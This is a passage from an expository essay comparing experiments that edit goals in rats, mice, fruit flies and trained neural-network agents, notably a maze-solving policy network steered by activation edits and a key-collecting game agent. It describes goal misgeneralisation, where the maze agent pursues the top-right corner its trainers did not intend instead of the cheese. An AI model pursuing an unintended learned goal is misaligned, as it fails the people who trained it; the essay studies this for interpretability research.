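Nine of the 24 active electrodes had failed to produce at least one of the three behaviours. Wise gave those rats five nights of stimulation with the missing object, following Valenstein's schedule, and only two of the nine electrodes gained a new behaviour. If experience could make stimulation produce behaviour toward any object, more of them should have changed.

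Two later studies supported Wise. In *Spontaneous changes in behaviors induced by electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus*, Milgram, Devor and Server stimulated 20 rats repeatedly without changing the test conditions. Rats that at first only ate or only drank usually came to do both, so a second behaviour can appear even when nobody takes away the food or water the rat first responded to.

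Devor, Wise and colleagues, in *Physiological control of hypothalamically elicited feeding and drinking*, used 17 rats that both ate and drank when stimulated. Food reduced the eating but not the drinking, while water reduced the drinking but not the eating. Depriving the rats of food or water had the opposite effects. If the current had produced one general urge to put things in the mouth, food and water should have affected both behaviours alike. These results are better evidence for separate systems than the thresholds are, since Wise accepted that similar thresholds for eating and drinking might mean that many of the same cells take part in both.

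Wise's account explains why a rat drinks when its food is gone, but not why it would refuse a different food, since a rat with an active hunger circuit should eat that too.

Rats would also press a bar to turn on the same electrodes, which was puzzling if the stimulation made them hungry. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes how this finding helped move psychologists away from theories in which animals act to reduce an unpleasant drive. On the newer view, the stimulation makes natural rewards more attractive without creating a need for them. That would fit both main results in rats if the stimulation attracts the rat to a particular food it has come to know under stimulation. Such a rat would learn to press a bar for that food and still ignore a substitute.

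Researchers can now stimulate more selectively with optogenetics, a method that makes chosen neurons sensitive to light. In *Optogenetic Activation of a Lateral Hypothalamic-Ventral Tegmental Drive-Reward Pathway*, animals ate when light activated a pathway that starts in the lateral hypothalamus. They sometimes picked up pieces of cardboard, but each time they moved them aside and ate a food pellet. When nine animals that had eaten under stimulation were later tested with water instead of food, none drank at any of the settings used in the feeding tests. Wise's account predicts this result if the light reached an eating circuit but not the drinking one. However, Valenstein's rats needed several nights to switch, so a short test with water could miss a slow change.

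### Switching on hunger neurons

AgRP neurons, named after a protein they produce, are a small group in another part of the hypothalamus. They become more active when an animal is short of calories and less active when it finds and eats food. Since 2011 researchers have switched them on in mice with light or with a drug that acts on an engineered receptor. Activating as few as 800 of them can make a mouse eat, and many researchers call them hunger neurons. As with the electrodes, though, eating alone does not prove that the animal is hungry.

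*Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* reports a test with a different means of feeding. Earlier experiments had used solid food and freely moving mice. In this one, the researchers held the mice's heads still and trained them to lick for a liquid food, then gave them at least five days of unlimited food before the test. Stimulation made the mice lick and consume more, so the neurons do not simply trigger the movements of walking to a pellet and biting it. However, the mice already knew this means of feeding, because they had learned it while on a restricted diet.

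Siemian and colleagues tested whether the stimulation resembles hunger to a mouse. They trained 35 mice in a box with two levers. Only one lever delivered sugar pellets after 22 hours without food, and only the other did after one hour, so a mouse had to choose its lever by how hungry it was. The mice took 60 sessions on average to learn this, and one needed 182.

Both levers delivered pellets during the tests. Six mice that had food until an hour before the test made more than 80% of their presses on the "fasted" lever when the researchers stimulated their AgRP neurons at the highest frequency. They did not press faster than before. By choosing the "fasted" lever, the mice treated the effect of the stimulation like a day without food. Neither a general urge to press nor a habit of eating would explain that choice.

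It is harder to find a case in these experiments where AgRP stimulation led a sated mouse to learn a new way to get food. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, well-fed mice with free access to food learned to press a new lever, but the lever switched on their AgRP neurons for five seconds and did not deliver food. The result shows that the stimulation can be rewarding, so an experimenter can't infer a desire for food from lever pressing if the lever also controls the stimulation. The 1965 experiment with rats remains the more direct evidence on learning a new way to get food.

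### Two kinds of stimulated eating

Siemian and colleagues also stimulated neurons in the lateral hypothalamus that release the chemical messenger GABA. Stimulating either these neurons or the AgRP neurons made sated mice eat once they knew the test box and its food pellets. The eating alone gave little reason to think that the two edits did different things.

The two groups differed when the food and the box were unfamiliar. Mice with stimulated AgRP neurons ate the new pellets at the first opportunity, but mice with stimulated GABA neurons did not. Stimulating the GABA neurons also did not reliably make sated mice choose the "fasted" lever, but the test used only six mice and the result was close to statistical significance (p = 0.055), so a weaker effect is possible.

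Another test examined whether the mice sought calories or just something to eat. They first had an hour with a sugary gel, then could choose between that gel and one with a calorie-free sweetener. AgRP stimulation increased their intake of only the sugary gel, while GABA stimulation increased their intake of both. It seems that AgRP stimulation made the mice seek calories, and GABA stimulation made them seek something to eat regardless of calories. Even AgRP stimulation affects more than eating, since it makes mice dig, groom and bury marbles when no food is available.

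The mice with stimulated GABA neurons failed at much the same point as the rats with electrodes, which would not accept a different food. The rats learned to press a bar to get food, which showed that the current had done more than trigger a set of movements. But their refusal of a different food showed that their new goal was narrower than a hungry animal's, so ordinary hunger is unlikely to explain their eating. Neither fact was visible while the rats were eating their usual food from the cage floor.

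## Flies given a new compass heading

An electrode in a rat's brain excites several circuits at once, but edits can be more precise in fruit flies. Researchers have mapped the connections between the fly's neurons, and they can use optogenetics and a laser to stimulate only some of the neurons of a single type. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, did this in a circuit that steers walking flies. In some flies they edited the signal for the direction the fly is trying to walk, and in others they edited the signal that makes it turn.

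### Walking under an artificial sun

The researchers held each fly in place on an 8 mm foam ball floating on air, so when the fly walked or turned, only the ball moved. A curved screen around the fly showed a single vertical bar. When the fly turned left, the bar moved right by the same angle, as a distant landmark would. The bar never grew larger as the fly walked, so it worked like the sun, which shows direction but can't be reached.

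Warm, hungry flies in this setup often pick a direction and walk that way for hundreds of body lengths, with the direction varying from fly to fly. This behaviour, called menotaxis, isn't good evidence of a goal by itself, because a fly that never turned would also walk straight. The researchers therefore occasionally made the bar jump by 90°, which to the fly is the same as being rotated. Flies often turned until the bar was back in its old position and then walked on.

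This is a relocation test on an unedited animal whose target is a direction. In *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* (2025), Weisman, Mohren and colleagues kept flies on such balls for a week or more and abruptly shifted the bar every hour. Individual flies repeatedly corrected for the shifts, and one ended up 264 metres from its starting point in the virtual world.

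But flies don't correct every jump. In *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024) analysed only 157 of 701 jumps of 90° as corrected in one set of recordings. An edited fly that sometimes drifts off its new course may therefore be doing no worse than an unedited fly.

### A compass signal and a goal signal

A group of neurons called EPG cells acts as the fly's compass. They form a ring, and at any moment one patch of the ring, called the bump, is more active than the rest. The bump moves around the ring as the fly turns. The bump's position for a given bar position differs from fly to fly, so a bump at the top of the ring may mean the bar is ahead of one fly and behind another.

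FC2 cells lie in the fan-shaped body, a nearby region of side-by-side columns. They also have a bump of activity, which shifts from column to column. While a fly walks steadily in its chosen direction, its heading and its goal are the same, and both bumps stay still. The 90° jumps separate heading from goal because they change the fly's heading but presumably not the direction it wants to go.

After each jump, the bar stayed still for two seconds before the fly regained control of it. During that time the EPG bump moved by about 90° on average, while the FC2 bump didn't measurably move. The main comparison used 14 trials from five flies for EPG and 17 trials from seven flies for FC2.

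The researchers kept only 7% of all trials, those in which the jump interrupted a long straight walk, the fly then returned to within 30° of its old heading, and the signal passed some quality checks. They had good reason to be this strict, because a fly that never turned back might have changed its goal. This leaves some doubt about the other 93%, but when the researchers dropped the two requirements on the fly's behaviour, 59% of trials qualified and the results were much the same.

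The FC2 bump may still not be where the fly stores its goal. The bump sometimes drifted while the fly's longer-term direction stayed the same, and Mussells Pires and colleagues suggest that the goal could be stored in the strengths of the connections to the FC2 cells. If so, editing FC2 activity overrides the goal signal without changing the stored goal.

### How two angles become a turn

To choose which way to turn, a fly needs both its goal direction and the direction it is facing. PFL3 cells combine these two signals. There are 24 of them, of which 12 send their output to the left side of the brain and 12 to the right. The fly tends to turn toward the side whose cells are more active in total.

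In the researchers' model, each cell's firing rate is

*f*(cos(*H* − *H*pref) + *d* cos(*G* − *G*pref))

*H* is the fly's heading and *G* its goal, while *H*pref and *G*pref are the heading and goal that excite the cell most. The number *d*, fitted at 0.63, sets how much the goal counts relative to the heading. The function *f* turns the sum into a firing rate:

*f*(*x*) = 29.23 × ln(1 + e^(2.17(*x* − 0.7)))

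The function *f* is nearly flat for low inputs and steep for high ones. If it were a straight line, the goal would add the same amount to the left and right totals and would not affect the turn.

The model has twelve columns, each with its own preferred goal, *G*pref, and two PFL3 cells, one for each side. Both cells in a column receive the same goal signal but prefer different headings. On average, the right-hand cell's preferred heading is 67.5° to the left of *G*pref, and the left-hand cell's is 67.5° to the right. These angles come from the brain's wiring, not from a fit to behaviour.

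For example, call the direction of the bar north, measure angles clockwise, and suppose the goal is north-east, or 45°. In the column that prefers this goal, the right-hand cell prefers a heading of −22.5° and the left-hand cell prefers 112.5°. If the fly faces north (*H* = 0°), the right-hand cell's input is cos 22.5° + 0.63 = 1.55, and the cell fires 58 times a second. The left-hand cell's input is cos 112.5° + 0.63 = 0.25, and that cell fires 9 times a second. If the fly faces east, the two rates are swapped.

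Adding up all twelve cells on each side gives these totals, in spikes per second:

| Heading | Goal | Right-hand cells | Left-hand cells | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | North-east | 221 | 126 | Right |
| East | North-east | 126 | 221 | Left |
| North-east | North-east | 182 | 182 | None |
| North | North-west | 126 | 221 | Left |

With the same goal, the fly turns right when facing north and left when facing east, and both turns bring it closer to north-east. The last row shows the effect of editing the goal. The fly faces north, as in the first row, but turns left.

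The two totals are also equal when the fly faces directly away from its goal. That balance is unstable, since any small turn leads to a larger one in the same direction, but a fly might still linger there. Westeinde and colleagues found that another group of cells, PFL2, is most active at this heading. Stimulating PFL2 cells made flies turn, often in an unpredictable direction, so the cells seem to speed up a turn without setting its direction.

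Mussells Pires and colleagues also tested the model by blocking the output of some PFL3 cells. In a task with six remembered directions, the affected flies held about 0.5 to 1.3 fewer of them than control flies. This small loss is about what the model predicts when roughly ten of the 24 cells are silent.

### Moving the goal signal

To edit the goal, the researchers aimed the laser at two places in the fan-shaped body, one at a time, about half its width apart. The full width represents a full circle, so the two places should represent nearly opposite directions. The laser stayed on one place for 30 seconds, then moved to the other after a minute's gap. Sixteen flies had light-sensitive FC2 cells, and ten control flies without these light-sensitive cells received the same treatment.

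The sixteen flies tended to settle on one heading for each place. The two headings were 166° apart on average, close to the 173° expected from the laser's positions. The control flies' headings for the two places overlapped much more.

Stimulating the same part of the fan-shaped body made different flies take different headings relative to the bar. This is expected if FC2 cells signal a direction in the fly's own compass, because each fly's compass lines up with the bar differently. It also counts against the simpler explanation that stimulating one place always makes a fly turn left and stimulating the other always makes it turn right.

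Flies that started further from the predicted heading took longer to reach it, and flies that were standing still took longer or were less likely to get there. An earlier edit of other cells in the same region had a similar effect. In *A neural circuit for wind-guided olfactory navigation*, Matheson, Lanz and colleagues (2022) activated a few scattered h∆C cells, different ones in each fly. Each fly walked in a reproducible direction, which differed between flies.

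The starting headings in the FC2 experiment varied on their own, so the trials are a modest relocation test. A stricter test would have been to jump the bar while the laser was on and see whether the flies turned back to the edited heading. Mussells Pires and colleagues describe no such jumps in these trials. They also left out the gaps between trials, because the weaker laser light used for imaging may have stimulated the cells too. It is therefore unclear whether an edited goal persists after stimulation ends.

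### Pushing the turning signal

The other edit came later in the circuit. The researchers stimulated the PFL3 cells' output on one side of the brain for two seconds, and the flies turned towards that side. On 8% of trials they didn't turn that way, even though the recordings showed more activity on the stimulated side, so something further along the circuit must sometimes block the signal. Stimulating PFL1 cells, which look similar but have different connections, produced no extra turning, so strong activity on one side isn't enough by itself to cause the turning.

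The two edits differ in how the turn depends on heading. A fly seeking a fixed direction has to turn left from about half of all headings and right from the other half, but stimulating PFL3 on the right made flies turn right on the great majority of trials. The 8% failure rate for PFL3 stimulation doesn't distinguish the two edits, because FC2 stimulation also failed at times. The FC2 edit changed a set point, the value that a control system works to restore, as a thermostat does with room temperature. The PFL3 edit acted like a redirected reflex, because it added a turn to one side without comparing the fly's heading with a new target.

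A weak push can still look like a new set point. Suppose the goal in the model remains north-east and the laser adds 95 spikes per second to the right-hand total. When the fly faces north-east, the right-hand total is now 277 and the left-hand total is 182, so the fly turns right. When it faces east, the right-hand total has fallen to 126 + 95 = 221, which equals the left-hand total, and the fly stops turning. It would then hold an easterly heading and correct small disturbances, although its goal signal still pointed north-east. With a push of more than about 135 spikes per second, the left-hand total could never match the right-hand total, and the fly would keep circling.

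Two seconds of stimulation is too short to show which of these would happen. A longer test could tell a weak push from a new goal by changing the fly's original goal during the stimulation, because a heading produced by a push would move with that goal. The same caution applies to edits in other agents, because a constant push can produce stable, self-correcting behaviour if the original goal is still active.

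The same contrast appears in flies' natural reflexes. In the task with remembered directions, air blew from one direction for 30 seconds. Flies turned into the wind while it blew, even when the researchers had silenced their EPG compass cells, because this only requires feeling which side the wind is on. The researchers then switched off the air and abruptly shifted the bar by 180°. Flies with working compass cells generally turned back to the direction the wind had come from, but those with silenced cells did not.

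### Moving the compass instead

A third edit changes the fly's record of its heading but not its goal. Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, stimulated cells that signal turns to the compass, which made the EPG bump jump as if the fly had rotated. The flies then typically turned in the direction that would bring the bump back by the shortest route, and it returned to its original position in 40% of trials.

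In the PFL3 model, the turn depends almost entirely on the difference between *H* and *G*, so moving the compass 90° one way has about the same immediate effect as moving the goal 90° the other way. The planner and the misinformed planner in the maze were just as hard to tell apart, but with the flies, recordings of the EPG bump can help. After a compass edit, a successful turn returns the bump to where it was before the edit, whereas after a goal edit the bump should end up in a new place.

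Rayshubskiy and colleagues also stimulated DNa02, a neuron that carries turning commands from the brain towards the legs. Activating it on one side made flies turn towards that side, but only slightly on average. This edit also affected the fly's turning without giving it a heading to hold.

### A bearing is not a place

The FC2 edit gave the flies a direction to walk in but no place to reach, since the bar stayed equally far away however long they walked. Mussells Pires and colleagues say that their tasks required flies to work out which way to walk but not necessarily how far. They speculate that the same circuit also steers insects towards particular places, but the stimulation experiments don't test this.

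No one put a barrier in the fly's way either. Like the straight-line agent in the blocked corridor, a fly steered only by this circuit would have no reason to leave its goal direction to get round an obstacle. A real fly might do so using other circuits. Since there is no target square to reach, the fly would pass the test if it walked round the barrier and then returned to the edited bearing.

Later work shows how flies use such bearings when searching for something. Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026), in *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, had flies walk on a ball in the dark through a virtual world, with a steady wind as their only external cue to direction. The world contained a strip of air smelling of cider vinegar. The flies followed the edge of the strip, repeatedly stepping out into clean air and coming back.

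Outside the strip, the flies had no cue in the air to its location, but the bump of activity in their FC2 cells began to point towards the edge several seconds before they turned that way. Inside the strip, the bump followed the fly's current heading. Silencing either FC2 or EPG cells made the flies worse at finding their way back, so the signal contributes to the turn.

The researchers then moved the strip 20 mm further away each time the fly left it. Flies kept walking in the right direction until they met it again, which an agent could do without knowing the distance. In another version, the researchers removed the strip while the fly was outside it. The flies kept walking in the direction that had previously led back to it, in some cases for hundreds of millimetres, and did not search around the spot where they had last smelled it. They had apparently stored a direction, but not a distance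 or place.

New experience can quickly change that direction. Flies that had followed a strip slanting one way rarely followed a second strip slanting the other way, because they kept heading in the direction that had worked for the first. The researchers then gave them a training session in which the smell appeared whenever the flies walked in the direction needed for the second strip. After one session the flies followed that strip significantly better, whereas training in the old direction made no difference.

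## A maze-solving network sent to a new square

The edited flies had a direction to hold but no destination to reach or obstacles to avoid. Both are present when a neural network moves a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found that changing one number inside such a network could often send the mouse to a square with no cheese. Their study is the starting point for edits of this kind in trained artificial agents, and they knew of no earlier work that had located a goal inside a trained policy network.

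### A mouse trained near one corner

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had already trained the network to study goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal its trainers did not intend. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small sets of weights to every part of a picture. At each step it receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the whole maze and assigns a probability to each of five actions: up, down, left, right and doing nothing. It has no memory, so these probabilities depend only on the current picture.

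The mouse always starts in the bottom-left corner. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. Reaching the cheese earned a reward and ended the episode. After 200 million steps of practice on 100,000 mazes, the mouse reached it nearly every time.

When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top right instead. Mini and colleagues call the square where these two routes split the decision square. They ran the network on 5,239 mazes with a decision square and with cheese outside the training region, and the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The tendency to go to the top right made the mouse miss real cheese in more than a quarter of these mazes, so it could also draw the mouse away from an edited target.

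### One activation out of 32,768

About halfway through the network, the picture is represented by 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations laid over the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and picked out 11 in which the high values are at the cheese's location and move with it. In channel 55, for example, the activation at the cheese is normally about 0.6, while most of the channel's other activations are slightly below zero.

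To test whether these channels affect behaviour by marking the cheese's position, the researchers replaced the channels' values with those from a second maze. If only the cheese's position matters, copying values from a maze with different walls but the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, doing so changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11% of cases. Copying from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed it in 40%.

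The 40% includes any change of action, even if the new action didn't lead towards the copied position. When that position was far from the top right, the mouse tended to ignore it and go to the top right, much as it does with real cheese. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry a little information about something other than the cheese.

A second measure gave a weaker result. Across every free square in 30 mazes, patching the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the cheese positions differed and 0.88% when they matched. Patching 11 other channels chosen at random changed them by 0.54% and 0.60% respectively, so the cheese's position made no clear difference for those channels. The gap for the original 11 channels is small, but the average hides large changes at a few forks because most squares have one sensible action wherever the cheese is.

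For the main edit, the researchers clamped a single activation in channel 55 at +5.5. They tuned this value, about nine times the natural one, by hand on one maze. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze, sometimes ignoring cheese in plain view. Clamping one activation in each of the 11 channels at +1.0 worked slightly better.

### A score for the direct path

Mini and colleagues measured success by what they call the normalised path probability, which is not a count of how often the mouse arrives. If the shortest path from the start to target T has *n* steps, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the correct action at the *i*th square on that path, then

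*P*(T) = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities along the path, so a distant target doesn't score lower merely because its path has more steps. The researchers removed the cheese from the maze, made every free square the target in turn, and averaged the scores. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they clamped only channel 55 and 0.695 when they clamped all 11 channels.

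It would be easy to read 0.647 as a success rate of about 65%. A small invented maze shows why that is wrong:

```
. . F . . . C
.   x     o
.   . . . T
.
S
```

The mouse starts at S, C is the corner it was trained to go towards, and T is the edited target. For now, x is floor and o is wall. The only path to T goes up four squares, right two to the fork at F, down two and right three, 11 steps in all. Suppose one edited network gives the correct action a probability of 0.95 everywhere except at F, where it moves down towards T only 2% of the time. Its score for T is (0.95¹⁰ × 0.02)^(1/11) = 0.67, although it follows the path to T only about 1% of the time. Another network gives the correct action a probability of 0.67 at every square and otherwise stands still. Its score is also 0.67, but it always reaches T eventually.

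The score is still useful for comparing edits on the same mazes. The network did better with real cheese on the target square than with any of the edits, so the researchers concluded that it has ways of tracking the cheese other than the 11 channels. The result with real cheese also provides the ceiling needed to calculate the score described earlier for blocked layouts. That score would have been a fairer summary than 0.647 alone.

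Targets far from the usual path to the top right were harder to reach. With a subset of seven channels clamped, the average score fell from about 0.9 for squares on that path to below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away, and it levelled off at around 0.2. A network that gave its five actions equal probability would score 0.2 for every square. The edited network still scored higher than the unedited one at every distance.

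Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) described the edit in the blog post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* some months before the paper. In the comments, a team member guessed that it would succeed about 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right. The team also had the impression, from a few examples, that the mouse was easier to redirect in larger mazes, but the average scores measured in the paper were lower in larger mazes.

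### Winding corridors but no second route

The invented maze is a fair test of some rival explanations. The straight-line agent from the worked example would go up two squares from S and get stuck. If the edit only added a push up and to the right, the mouse would go straight past F and end up at C. To reach T, it has to go up, right, down and right again while the edit stays the same. The mouse would take the first six steps towards C even without the edit, so the edit's effect shows only from the fork onwards.

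The real mazes are a similar test, because a given activation in channel 55 marks the same part of the picture in every maze but the walls differ, so the same edit has to produce different moves each time. Mini and colleagues computed their scores on 100 mazes. When the edit worked on squares off the usual path, the mouse reached them by many different routes, which is good evidence against a redirected reflex. The evidence is much weaker for remote squares, because the mouse seldom followed the path to them.

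But none of these trials removes a route that the mouse would otherwise have taken. The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one path between any two squares. If an experimenter puts a wall at x in the invented maze, no agent can reach T. Tolman and Honzik's rats had three routes to the food, so closing one was informative. In these mazes, a simple barrier would show only what the mouse does when its target is unreachable.

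One way around this is to move a wall instead of adding one. If x becomes wall and o becomes floor, the maze still has no loops, and T is still 11 steps from S, but the mouse now has to go straight on at F and turn down three squares later. The edited network would pass only if it changed its choice at the fork between the two versions. This test is better than building mazes with loops, because the training mazes had none, and the network might fail for that reason even with real cheese.

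A follow-up study, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), used such a pair of mazes, though with real cheese and no edited target. The mazes differ in the position of one wall, which determines whether the way to the cheese is up or right. The activations of channel 121, in the last convolutional layer, added up to 36.7 when the way was up and 1.9 when it was right. By this layer, the network has combined the cheese's position with the walls, and the result is close to an instruction to move in a certain direction.

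Editing channel 121 is therefore more like editing the fly's turning signal than editing its goal signal. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse found the cheese 52% of the time with the channel set to zero, up from 40% without the edit. The mouse rarely needs to go up to reach that corner, so removing an upward push helped. The edit made the mouse reach one place more often without giving it a new target, which is another reason not to infer a goal from arrivals alone.

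Another edit to the same network gave more mixed results. Turner (2023), in *Maze-solving agents*, made a steering vector from the difference in activations between two versions of a maze, one of which had an extra corridor to the extreme top right. Adding the vector drew the mouse all the way to the corner in mazes where it had stopped short. A vector from one maze often worked in another, but in one case the effect looked more like "go up and then right" than a pull towards the corner. A vector from a small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a larger one. Small mazes sit in the middle of the picture with walls filling the space around them, so that vector probably marked the spot in the picture where the small maze's corner had been.

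Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether an unedited network from the same family prefers the corner or just prefers going up. They built a map where the mouse could go up or left, and going left brought it closer to the top-right corner along the maze's path. The network chose left with 96% probability. One map is thin evidence, but it can distinguish the two explanations, while even hundreds of ordinary mazes could not if the way to the corner was usually up.

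### Distance through the walls

If the network valued the cheese the way the planner in the worked example does, only the number of steps to the cheese would affect its choice at a fork. Mini and colleagues found signs that straight-line distance also matters, even though the mouse can't walk through walls. They used logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of factors, to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. The factors were the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, the straight-line distance between them, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner. The regression correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese.

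All three weights were negative, so for the same number of steps, cheese that was further away in a straight line attracted the mouse less often. The researchers described this as a goal that visual closeness helps to activate.

This result is uncertain. The two distances from the decision square are strongly correlated (0.886), and a commenter on the blog post warned that in such cases even the sign of a weight can be misleading. When the researchers left straight-line distance to the cheese out of the regression, accuracy fell only to 81.7%. When they included six related factors instead of three, the weight on that distance became positive. They repeated the analysis on 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, including this one, and the weight was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. Mini and colleagues were confident that the number of steps matters and "more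 cautious" about straight-line distance, though they suspected that both matter.

A direct comparison also supports an effect of the number of steps. In two mazes with the same straight-line distance, the mouse was far less likely to go for the cheese when the path was longer. Comparing mazes with equal paths and different straight-line distances would test the disputed effect of straight-line distance better than any regression.

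If the effect is real, tests of an edited target need to account for it. A network could choose its destination partly by how close things look in the picture, even if it follows corridors correctly once it has chosen. It would then miss some distant targets it could find its way to, because they have too little influence on its choice at the fork. The third factor has a similar effect. In one maze, the mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese near the top right, but in another it wouldn't go two squares out of its way for cheese near the start. An edited target near the start may fail for the same reason, so a fair test would compare it with real cheese on the same square.

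### A motivation or a belief

Turner and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter on the post asked why they did not call it the network's belief about where the cheese is, since that belief is the obvious thing that should change inside an agent when someone moves the cheese.

One of the team replied that changing where the agent thinks the cheese is counts as redirecting its motivation. By "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant the part of the network's computation that draws the mouse toward some part of the maze, and toward the cheese when there is any. On this view, a motivation must be made of simpler parts that are not themselves motivations, and a channel that records where the cheese is can be one of those parts. According to another reply, several channels mark the cheese but seem to push the mouse toward it under slightly different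 conditions, so each may do more than record a location.

The commenter accepted that motivations are built from simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, it is hard to work out which false belief would make it put red balls in a blue basket. Changing its values would be more direct. The team member agreed, and said it was more important to understand how networks come to have motivations.

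The disagreement is partly about words, but the two readings do describe different edits. Suppose the network gives each square *q* a value

*v*(*q*) = *w* × *b*(*q*) + *u*(*q*)

where *w* is how much it values cheese, *b*(*q*) is how strongly it believes that there is cheese on *q*, and *u*(*q*) is any value it places on the square itself. A belief edit raises *b* at the edited target. A goal edit raises *u*. If *w* is 10, then raising *b* from 0 to 1 and raising *u* from 0 to 10 both add 10 to the square's value.

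The routes depend only on *v* and the walls, so the two edited networks will take the same steps in every maze, like the planner and the misinformed planner in the worked example.

To separate the two, an experimenter has to change one part of the sum. Making cheese worthless, the way Dickinson spoiled the rat's food, would set *w* to zero. A mouse that went to T because it believed there was cheese there would lose interest, while one that valued T itself would still go. This is hard to do with this network, because the value of cheese is built into its weights, and retraining it to avoid cheese could also change what channel 55 does. A game with several kinds of object, like the one in a 2026 study of a network that collects keys, gives the experimenter more options, because an edit can change which object the agent seeks while every object stays in view.

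Some evidence inside the network favours the belief reading. The high values in channel 55 mark the cheese wherever it is, including places where the mouse usually ignores it. If they marked the mouse's current destination, they should not stay on the cheese while the mouse heads for the top right.

The researchers' other main edit supports the same conclusion. With the mouse at its starting square, they subtracted the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese to get a "cheese vector". They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every step. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Random numbers of a similar size made the mouse's moves incoherent, so the drop wasn't just a result of damaging the network.

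Adding the vector had almost no effect, though it should have made the mouse pursue cheese more strongly if the vector measured the strength of that goal. The vector also worked in other mazes only when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Both results make sense if subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one location and adding it repeats what the network can already detect. This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, since in a few mazes the edited network behaved differently from an unedited network shown the same maze without cheese. Still, these edits look more like changes to what the network detects in the maze than changes to its goal.

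### Arriving where there is no cheese

What the mouse does after it reaches T could show whether T was its destination, which the route alone can't. If T lies on the way to the top right, the mouse will pass through it without any edit, and the normalised path probability will be high. A mouse that was heading for T should stay near it, or come back if the experimenter moves it a few squares away. The researchers' score ends at the target square, so it doesn't measure this, except when the target is the starting square and the score is the probability of doing nothing.

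Requiring the mouse to stand still at T would be too strict. In training, an episode ended as soon as the mouse touched the cheese, so the network never had to decide what to do after reaching it. When Trim and Grayston put the mouse in the top-right corner, which the unedited network tends to seek, and the cheese at the bottom left, the most likely action was to move down, at about 51%. A mouse that steps off T may therefore still have been heading there. Whether it stays near T for the next 50 steps would be better evidence than its first move.

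What the agent does after reaching T can also help to separate a false belief from a new goal, but only if the agent can correct its beliefs. If it went to T because it believed there was cheese there, it should find none and look elsewhere, whereas an agent that valued T itself would have no reason to leave.

The maze network is a poor subject for this test. It receives a picture of the whole maze at every step, so the empty square is visible before the mouse sets off, yet the edit still works. The clamp holds channel 55 at +5.5 even after the mouse arrives, so the network can't correct that signal whatever the picture shows. If the experimenter releases the clamp, the network has no memory of it and immediately returns to its unedited behaviour, as it would after either a belief edit or a goal edit.

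A better subject would be an agent that has a memory and can see what is on a square only from close by. The experimenter would edit the memory only once, before the agent set off. If the agent reached T, found nothing and went to search other squares, that would point to a false belief about where the cheese was. If it stayed at T, or kept returning after the experimenter moved it away, a new goal would be the better explanation, provided the agent could still correct its beliefs after the edit. The experimenter could check this by secretly taking the cheese from a square and seeing whether an unedited agent leaves.

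## A key-collecting network switched to another key

A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town extended the work on the maze network to a game with four objects. After an edit changes which object the agent goes for first, the experimenter can swap the objects' positions to find out whether the edit directs the agent to an object or to a place.

### A gem behind three locks

In the game Heist, the agent has to steal a gem from a maze. In the hardest levels the gem is behind a blue, a green and a red lock, which the agent has to open in that order. *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023) explains that each lock needs a key of the same colour. Easier levels have fewer locks or none. According to *EnvGen* (2024), the game gives points only for the gem, so a key is useful only for the lock it opens. An agent that plays well therefore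 always collects the keys in the order blue, green, red.

The Cape Town researchers trained a network on an unlimited supply of new levels. It had five convolutional layers, a third as many as the maze network, and earned an average reward of 9.99 out of a possible 10. If an edited version fails to reach a key, an inability to navigate ordinary mazes is unlikely to be the reason.

The main tests used a cross-shaped maze with the gem and the three keys in separate arms. The maze had no locks, so the keys were useless, and an agent whose only goal was the gem would go straight to it. The unedited network still took the blue key first in 93% of runs.

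This resembles Dickinson's test of habit, in which a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. But keys and locks come in pairs in ordinary levels, so the network probably never had a chance to learn that a key without its lock is worthless. Either way, its first choice in the cross comes from a learned order rather than from working out what it needs to reach the gem.

### One number added everywhere

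The idea for the first edit came from a test in a T-shaped maze. The researchers ran the network through the maze once and, at each step, recorded its activations for four versions of the picture that differed only in the object at the end of one arm. The same channels responded to all four objects, so there was no separate set for each object comparable to the maze network's cheese channels. The average activation levels differed between objects, but they rose and fell together over the run, with average correlations of 0.96 in one layer and 0.93 in the next.

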